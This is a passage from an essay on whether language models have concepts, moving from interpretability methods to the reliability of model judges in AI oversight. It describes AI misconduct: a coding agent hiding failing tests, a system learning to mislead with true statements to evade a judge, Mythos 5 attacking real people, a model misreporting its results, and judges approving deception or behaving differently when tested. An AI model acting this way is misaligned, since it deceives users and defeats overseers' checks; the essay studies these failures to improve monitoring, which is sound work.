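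Beckmann and Queloz argue that features like these give a model a functional analogue of conceptual understanding. In their view, understanding means grasping connections, and a concept connects the many ways one thing can appear. A feature does this when it responds to "San Francisco's most famous landmark", a French description and a photograph, and then shapes what the model writes. They accept that correlation alone would not be enough, because any system that compresses text well will contain some quantities that correlate with what the text is about. They therefore rely on the steering experiment for evidence that the feature also affects what the model writes.

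This is good evidence for the re-identification that Millikan describes, in which a thinker recognises the same thing under different descriptions. It is weaker evidence that a model meets the generality constraint. A feature could respond to the bridge in twenty languages and still not help the model work out whether the bridge would fit across the Thames. To test for recombination, researchers would have to check whether later layers can use the same feature in unfamiliar combinations.

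Beckmann and Queloz also stress that simpler methods, such as relying on shallow correlations, persist alongside such features. In their example, Othello-GPT seemed to rely less on its representation of the board towards the end of a game. The researchers who noticed this suggested that, with few squares left, simple rules of thumb could predict a move with less computation. Later work cited by Millière and Buckner found that the board representation itself depends on a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules.

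Finding an ARTHRITIS feature in a chat model would therefore not establish that any particular diagnosis depended on it. The model might use the feature when a case is described carefully but repeat a stock phrase when the case is familiar. Researchers could test this by suppressing the feature in each case separately. If a diagnosis stayed the same, that would suggest the model had reached it without relying on the feature.

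### The researcher's labels

The Othello experiments also show how much probe results depend on the choice of labels. The first team labelled each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes made many mistakes with these labels, while nonlinear probes had error rates as low as 1.7%, which suggested that the model stored the board nonlinearly. Nanda and colleagues then relabelled the discs as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, and linear probes could read every square almost perfectly. The model did represent the board linearly, but in terms of whose discs they were rather than their colour.

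A probe can also mislead by detecting a property that only resembles the intended one. Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes trained to tell true statements from false ones. According to Millière and Buckner, the probes did worse than chance on negations of the same statements. They had probably learned a superficial correlate of truth, such as being a simple positive sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia. A probe that classified the original statements correctly but ignored the word "not" would get every negation wrong.

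Räz (2023) argues in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* that any set of examples used to specify a concept fits more than one concept, and that better examples can reduce this problem but not remove it. Where people see an aeroplane, an image classifier may detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Adding pictures of drainpipes as negative examples would rule out some of these alternatives. This is Quine's point about reference, and it also applies to ARTHRITIS. Unless the negative examples include bursitis, sore toes without gout and sprained ankles, a probe for arthritis may detect sore joints in general.

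### Names that promise too much

A sparse autoencoder does not need labels fixed in advance, but someone still has to name the features it finds. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys the usual method, in which a language model receives the texts that most strongly activate a neuron or feature and describes what they share. These descriptions are often too broad, and they vary with the prompt and the model that writes them.

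Researchers can score a description of a neuron by asking another model to predict from it how strongly the neuron will respond to each token of a new text, then comparing the predictions with the actual activations. When Bills and colleagues did this in 2023 for the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, only about 1,000 descriptions, or roughly one in 300, scored 0.8 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. The models that wrote the descriptions were much weaker than today's, and better descriptions might have scored higher. A high score also doesn't prove that a description is accurate, because the predicting model may guess activation patterns well even from an inaccurate one.

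Researchers who look only at a feature's strongest activations are especially likely to give it a name that overstates how well it matches a concept. The texts that activate a feature most strongly might all concern arthritis, while tennis elbow, creaking hinges and complaints about getting old activate it more weakly. Anyone who wants to call it an ARTHRITIS feature should check these weaker activations, and also whether it fails to activate when arthritis is described in plain language.

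Features may also depend on accidents of training. *From Found to Designed* (Shani, 2026) cites comparisons in which researchers repeated the training from different random starting points. Only a fraction of the features from sparse autoencoders appeared consistently, and those tended to be functionally important. Shani concludes that the field still needs criteria to distinguish a concept that a model encodes from a feature that merely correlates with the tool used to find it. A feature that appears every time is more likely to come from the model than from the method, but its label can still be wrong.

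Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, trace the trouble to a missing theory. Nobody has said exactly how the numbers in an activation should relate to the concepts that people use, so there is no principled way to decide whether a feature captures one. They prove that under certain assumptions each activation is approximately

x ≈ A ℓ + k

where ℓ lists the logarithms of the probabilities of various concepts given the text, A is a table of weights and k is a constant. A feature for arthritis would then have a definite meaning, namely how probable it is, given the text, that arthritis is among the factors behind it. The proof assumes that concepts generate the text in the first place and that the text leaves almost no doubt about which ones are involved. Case notes that leave the diagnosis open do not fit the second assumption, and those are the cases in which a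 doctor would most like to know what the model represents.

### Individual neurons

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because they thought individual neurons were too mixed to interpret. Feldhus and Kopf state the standard view that a single neuron often responds to many unrelated inputs. In image models, for example, researchers had found neurons that responded to both cats and cars. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, concluded that networks probably learn some human concepts but do not represent them in individual units, because units often respond only weakly to the concept they supposedly represent and do not function as that concept should.

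Freiesleben describes Olah and colleagues as perhaps the strongest defenders of the opposite view. In 2020 they examined many neurons by constructing inputs that activated each one as strongly as possible, and concluded that individual neurons store separate concepts.

If they were right, and the same held for language models, researchers could study many of a model's own components directly and rely less on an autoencoder's reconstruction of them. This would weaken the worry that features are products of the method. It would not solve the problem of names, since a neuron's one main function can correspond to no human concept. It also would not show that each concept has its own neuron, since a model might need thousands of neurons, each with one main function, to tell arthritis from bursitis.

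### Influence and content

Steering a model doesn't establish what the steered state represents. The bridge experiment pushed a feature to ten times its normal maximum, a condition that ordinary text never produces. The model might talk about the bridge constantly if the feature represented the bridge, but also if it merely made words such as "bridge", "cables" and "orange" more likely. Beckmann and Queloz are right that the feature has systematic effects, but both hypotheses predict much the same effects.

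An intervention is more informative when the proposed content predicts a specific, less obvious change. In the Othello experiments, researchers altered the model's representation of one disc. The model then produced moves that were legal on the altered board but illegal on the real one. Which moves become legal depends on how that disc lines up with the others, so a general bias towards certain words could not explain the result.

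In a comparable test for arthritis, researchers could take the notes on the woman with the inflamed bursa and shift the model's activations by a normal amount, to the values they usually have when the joint is inflamed. The model should then diagnose arthritis and change its advice about treatment, but still give her age correctly and recommend resting the knee. The test could miss a real representation, because later layers sometimes compensate for a change.

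Freiesleben requires that part of a network respond to instances of a concept and that removing or altering that part change how the concept functions. A state could pass this test in one setting and fail it in another. The philosopher Florian Boge calls such states functional concept proxies, because they play a concept's inferential role in certain contexts but lack its meaning and its relations to other concepts. For example, if an ARTHRITIS state affected a model's diagnoses but not which kitchen gadget the model suggested for a cook with stiff knuckles, the state would look more like a proxy than a concept.

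### What the three accounts gain

Interventions are most useful to inferentialists. Piantadosi and Hill hold that internal relations give a model's states their meaning, and interventions can reveal the direction of an inference, which distances between activations cannot. Activating the state for arthritis should make the model conclude that the patient has joint trouble, but activating the state for joint trouble should not make it conclude that the patient has arthritis. Interventions are much less useful for Brandom's version of inferentialism, because nothing in an activation could make a model answerable for what it asserts.

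On an ability-based account, internal evidence helps explain an ability and predict where it will fail. It can also help show what a chat model retains after developers train it to refuse every medical question. If a probe can still distinguish arthritis from bursitis in the model's activations, the information has survived, and an intervention that suppresses the refusals could show whether the model can still use it.

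Internal evidence gives referentialists a candidate for the state that refers and helps show which property that state tracks. Suppose a doctor's diagnosis of "arthritis" conflicts with the findings in the same notes. A state that tracks the findings is a better candidate for the concept ARTHRITIS than one that tracks the diagnosis. But the findings are also text, so this evidence doesn't by itself show that the state refers to the disease.

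### Where the text ends

Goldstein and Levinstein observe that if carrying information about something were enough to represent it, language models would face no special obstacle to representing the world. Smoke carries information about fire, and a model's activations can carry information about patients through what people write. But on Fred Dretske's strict notion of information, a state carries the information that a patient has arthritis only if she has it. Such a state could never be wrong, and representations can be, so carrying information in this sense is not enough for representation.

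Harding's tests apply relative to a task that the researcher specifies, and she notes that all the properties she discusses can be understood as properties of language. She does not claim to settle what makes a model's states refer to things in the world. Putnam's Twin Earth shows why probes cannot settle that question. Every probe and intervention would give the same results on two models with identical weights, even if one had learned from texts about H₂O and the other from texts about XYZ.

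Researchers could train a probe on better labels, such as laboratory results instead of doctors' opinions, and it might accurately predict which patients have arthritis. But a text-only model receives information about the disease only through descriptions of it, so an activation that carries information about the disease also carries information about those descriptions. Researchers would still need a theory of reference to say which of the two the activation refers to.

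## When a model's judgement can be trusted in oversight

Developers who use a language model to check other AI systems act on its verdicts, whatever its internal states refer to. They often have little choice, because AI agents produce far more text than people can read. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute, say that language models now commonly review an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both.

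Some model judges grade answers. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) describes HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations where a language model decides whether each answer meets criteria written by physicians. Other judges apply written principles. According to *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), OpenAI has proposed a judge for political bias in ChatGPT, instructed to flag personal political opinions, lopsided coverage and remarks that dismiss the user's viewpoint.

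Model judges also look for misconduct. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. Claude found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. Nobody could read 9.2 million transcripts to confirm this, so confidence that there were no others as serious depends on whether Claude would have recognised one.

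### What the judge has to recognise

A verdict of "not deceptive" is useful only if the judge applies the concept DECEPTION to the same answers as the people who rely on the verdict. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) adapts a definition from psychology, on which a model deceives if it deliberately conceals or fabricates information to create or maintain a belief that it considers false. The instructions for a judge in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) are similar. They exclude honest mistakes, obvious fiction and harmful behaviour that a model doesn't try to hide, and they count withholding information only when the evidence suggests an attempt to leave someone with a false impression.

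Suppose a user asks a coding agent whether a program it wrote works. The agent has seen two tests fail, so it leaves them out of the final run and replies, "All the tests in the final run passed." The reply is true but deceptive. Another agent misreads a log and reports that every test passed, which is an honest mistake. To tell these cases apart, a judge has to work out what each agent believed and what it was trying to make the user believe.

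People disagree about whether some cases count as deception, such as an advertisement that mentions only a product's strengths. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* warns that a model judge that must return a verdict on an unclear case makes its own value judgement while appearing only to follow its instructions. To apply DECEPTION as people do, a model must therefore also recognise when a case is unclear.

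### A judge that looks for falsehoods

Imagine a judge that equates deception with false statement. FALSE STATEMENT is a proxy concept for DECEPTION, since both apply to ordinary lies but they differ in other cases. A developer tests the judge on 1,000 answers, of which 20 are deceptive. Fifteen of these contain lies, and the other five mislead with true statements. For simplicity, suppose the 980 honest answers contain no mistakes. The judge flags the fifteen answers with lies and clears the rest, so it is right about 995 answers.

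The developer then trains the judged system to avoid being flagged, and it learns to mislead only with truths.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers that contain a lie | 15 | 0 |
| Deceptive answers that contain only truths | 5 | 20 |
| Judge's accuracy | 99.5% | 98% |
| Share of deceptive answers caught | 75% | 0% |
| Share of cleared answers that are deceptive | 0.5% | 2% |

The system can shift from lies to misleading truths without planning to, because training penalises only what leads to lies. The judge's accuracy hardly falls, but only 2% of answers are deceptive, so a judge that approved every answer without reading it would also be 98% accurate. At first, the judge's approval reduced the chance that an answer was deceptive from 2% to 0.5%, but after the shift, approval no longer lowers that chance.

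Honest mistakes would cause the opposite problem. If 30 of the 980 honest answers contained a factual error, the original judge would flag those too, and two-thirds of its 45 accusations would be false.

Some real judges have reasoned like this one. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) asked people to argue for various statements and recorded whether each person believed what they argued. One person argued, correctly, that camels store fat in their humps, but believed that they store water. The researchers stressed in their instructions to the model judges that intention mattered more than factual accuracy. Mistral-7B, a small open model, still labelled this person's argument non-deceptive for "providing correct information". When it wrongly labelled sincere arguments deceptive, the reason it gave most often was that the writer had misrepresented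 facts or science.

All the models that Velutharambath and colleagues tested, including the larger GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, did little better than chance on these arguments. That alone is weak evidence that they lacked the concept DECEPTION. The researchers found no reliable sign in the wording of whether an author was sincere, so even a judge who fully grasped the concept might have done no better. Mistral's stated reasons are more revealing, although a model's explanation may not describe what produced its verdict.

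*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) found that models also treated vagueness, hesitation and filler words as signs of deception, even though honest people forget things and the writer of a fake review can invent plenty of detail. These models are now old, and current judges may do better, but the studies still show which cases a developer should include in a test.

### From a shared concept to a reliable verdict

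Suppose that a better judge does have the concept DECEPTION. An argument for trusting it might run as follows:

1. The judge has the same concept of deception as people.
2. A judge that has this concept can recognise deceptive answers, including unfamiliar kinds.
3. The judge uses this ability when it grades.
4. Its verdict reports what it has recognised.

So if the judge clears an answer, the answer is probably not deceptive.

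On a referential account, the judge can easily have the concept of deception, because it learned the word from people who used it to talk about deception. Even the judge that looks for falsehoods might have the concept but be mistaken about deception, just as Burge's patient had a false belief about arthritis. Its verdict on the coding agent would still be wrong. Since a judge can have the concept without the skill to apply it correctly, shared reference gives no reason to expect fewer wrong verdicts.

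Inferential accounts narrow this gap. A judge with the right inferences would conclude that an agent was being deceptive if it chose true words to create a false belief. But the judge might still read a long log without noticing that two tests had disappeared. And if no single inference is essential to a concept, the judge could have the concept DECEPTION but lack the inference the developer most needs. Brandom's version also requires the judge to be answerable for its verdicts and give reasons for them. The developer could then ask why it cleared an answer, but in earlier experiments, some models gave up correct claims when challenged with unsound arguments.

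On ability-based accounts, having the concept of deception includes being able to recognise deception, at least under favourable conditions. The developer therefore needs much more evidence to show that a judge has the concept. Catching familiar lies would not be enough, since a judge that only looks for falsehoods can do that too.

A model can also have a concept and fail to act on it. In July 2026, during a security test, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It could evidently apply the concept HARM to the case, but this did not stop it. Mythos 5 was acting as an agent, but a model acting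 as a judge could fail in a similar way. It might recognise that an answer is misleading when asked about deception, yet give the same answer full marks for helpfulness.

Finally, a judge might detect that an answer is deceptive and approve it anyway, for example because its training rewarded verdicts that people liked. Tests might not reveal this, because good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence when a model can recognise the test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports signs that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving systems are weakening.

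### Verdicts that depend on the wording

Even a judge that understands its instructions may respond to features of them that should not matter. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the scales in judges' instructions, so that on a five-point scale 1 meant "excellent" instead of 5. They left the descriptions of each level unchanged and converted each reversed score s to 6 − s. A judge that followed the descriptions would give the same converted score as before. But judges sometimes disagree with themselves even when nothing changes, so Kim and colleagues calculated

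Δ = A_same − A_reversed

where A_same is how often two runs with the original scale agreed, and A_reversed is how often the original and converted scores agreed. When grading summaries, the open model Gemma-4-31B agreed with itself 97.7% of the time on the original scale and 80.8% across the reversal, a drop of about 17 percentage points. For GPT-5.4 the drop was about four points. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, agreement fell in 34 of the 35 combinations.

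These judges probably had the concept EXCELLENT but failed to apply it because their habit of giving good answers high numbers interfered.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, distinguished changes in what a policy means from changes in how it is worded. Their judges read records of AI agents' actions and decided whether the agents had complied with a safety policy. When a lenient policy replaced a strict one, four fairly small judges changed between 32% and 71% of their verdicts, almost always from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should have. Rewriting the policy without changing its meaning should have had no effect, but moving its exceptions to the beginning changed more verdicts than running the judge again did, by up to 9.1 percentage points.

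In Weng and colleagues' results, the lenient policy affected judges much more than rewording did, which seems to contradict their conclusion that judges react to both kinds of change with comparable strength. The strongest judge they tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed 59% of its verdicts under the lenient policy, but rewording the policy changed no more than a rerun did. They still rate it "fragile", largely because 31% of its changed verdicts concerned clear cases and equivalent wordings. Given the rerun comparison, those changes may be ordinary variation between runs. The results for the smaller judges are more worrying, because developers often use cheap models to check large volumes of text.

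A judge model's instructions about deception can also change its verdict. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) compared two versions of a judge's prompt. One test answer warned of danger on a delivery route but did not state that the risk of meeting militant checkpoints was 35%. The judge called the answer truthful under one prompt and deceptive under the other. A human annotator considered it truthful because it disclosed the danger.

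*Agreement Without Alignment* reports that clarifying rubrics without using human labels made model judges agree more with one another, but not more with human graders. A developer who sees several judges agree still has to check whether they are applying the right concept.

### Judges with the same blind spots

A second judge helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. If two judges each miss a quarter of the 20 deceptive answers, and their mistakes are independent, only about one will get past both (20 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 1.25). If both miss answers because they equate deception with falsehood, they will miss the same five.

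Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. They started from an earlier measure,

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of questions that two models both get right or both get wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their mistakes were independent. For two models that are 90% accurate, c_exp is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If c_obs is 0.91, then k is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' own measure also uses the probabilities that models assign to each option and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

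Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark 39 models' answers to exam questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this was deserved, since accurate models tend to resemble one another. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for every judge. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

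Across another 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. These results are correlational and concern models from 2024 or earlier, but the newer models that Wu and Xiao compared also shared many of their errors. Choosing a more self-consistent judge does not solve this problem, because the more consistent models in Mancoridis and Hitzig's study reproduced more mistakes.

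Differences between models can also help in training. When Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on weaker models' labels, the stronger models improved more on tasks where the two models had initially been less alike.

### Concepts that people and models do not share

Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that developers need to align an AI system's concepts with people's before they can align its values. Their examples include an image classifier that learned to apply "wolf" to pictures with snow in the background, and a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian, in their view because it had no concept of someone crossing the road away from a crossing. They also describe young children who think that a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one containing the same amount. Such a child might agree with an adult that they should share their juice fairly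 and still object to an equal division. Similarly, a model acting as a judge could follow its developer's rule of giving every deceptive answer the lowest mark, but have the wrong idea of which answers are deceptive.

This is a good reason to check a judge's concepts before relying on its values, but Mythos 5 shows that sharing a concept is not enough. Some differences between concepts have no practical effect. Rane and colleagues cite Quine's example of a linguist who hears "gavagai" when a rabbit appears and cannot tell whether it means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part". A rabbit detector would go off at the same moments under either meaning. For oversight, a difference matters only if it changes a verdict, now or in a case that might arise later.

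A model may also track something useful that people have no concept for. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) discusses this possibility in science. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintentional cues from people around him. Boge's "actually smart" Hans is a neural network that succeeds because it has learned a real pattern that its users cannot recognise. He thinks networks do this with functional concept proxies rather than real concepts. His examples include AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Even if scientists did not understand how AlphaFold2 made its predictions, they could compare them with measured structures.

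A developer has no comparable measurement of deception. Suppose a model acting as a judge flags answers because of a pattern that does precede harm, and "deceptive" is the nearest available label. Its disagreements with human graders would look like errors, and training to correct them might remove its useful ability to detect the pattern.

People's first impressions can be wrong even when they have the concept they need. In a tentative forum post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) recalls testing Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that tempt a model to cheat. The grader marked some attempts as cheating, but the model's account of them seemed so honest that peralice suspected a bug in the grader. A closer look showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own code. A judge trained to match that first impression would have learned to clear these attempts.

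In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a general version of this difficulty, the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The system's internal states might register the theft even though the video looks normal. Developers could train a "reporter", a component that reads these states and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

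Overseers want a reporter that translates what the system has registered into human terms. But training might instead produce one that predicts what a person watching a video of the events would believe. Both reporters give the same answer whenever people can tell what happened, so people's labels cannot favour the translator in those cases. When the video fools people, the reporters' answers differ, but the labels are wrong.

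A model trained to judge deception could instead learn to predict whether a human grader would feel misled. It would then judge any answer that fooled the grader to be honest. A probe for deception has the same weakness if its labels come from people who can be fooled. Another difficulty, from Boge's argument, is that some of what a model registers may not translate into concepts that people already have.

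### Whether measured reliability is enough

A developer might object that trusting a judge does not require settling whether it has concepts. People trust a smoke alarm, which does not have the concept FIRE, because it goes off when there is smoke and rarely otherwise. If a developer knows how often a judge misses deception and how often it wrongly flags it, learning that the judge has the concept DECEPTION seems to add nothing.

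This is right when the answers to be judged resemble those in the test, the test labels come from a trustworthy source, and the judged systems do not adapt to the judge. A model that sorts customers' questions by subject can meet these conditions. The developer still needs to measure more than accuracy, because accuracy alone did not reveal the failure of the judge that looked for falsehoods. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also examines whether irrelevant features such as the order of the answers affect a judge, whether different judges make independent errors, and whether other people can audit the procedure.

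The developer has to repeat the measurements after replacing the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that no single correction can restore the old scores if the new judge ranks some answers differently. It recommends testing a new judge on a fixed set of reference cases before using it for anything important.

Rare misconduct is hard to measure because there are few examples. If a judge catches all n cases in a random sample, the lowest catch rate compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

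0.05^(1/n)

If a model finds every known case in a test, the 95% lower confidence bound on its detection rate is about 47% for four cases and about 99% for 300. Claude found all four known incidents in Anthropic's transcripts, so it could still miss about half of such incidents. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because incidents people have already found are likely to be easier to spot than the rest.

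No sample is large enough to protect against a change in the judged system's behaviour. In the invented example, the developer could have measured the 75% catch rate perfectly and still caught nothing later. To foresee this, the developer would have had to ask what the judge was responding to. Theories of concepts help answer that question by suggesting tests that an ordinary sample might leave out, such as true but misleading statements, honest mistakes and interventions on the state that seems to represent deception.

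A defender of measurement can accept these tests and still say that the results alone justify trusting the judge. An ability-based account leaves little to dispute, since passing the tests is evidence of the abilities that make up having the concept. A referentialist can agree that the judge's reference adds little to the developer's confidence. But the developer still needs a standard for deciding which answers in the test were deceptive, and that requires people who have the concept and enough time and information to apply it correctly.
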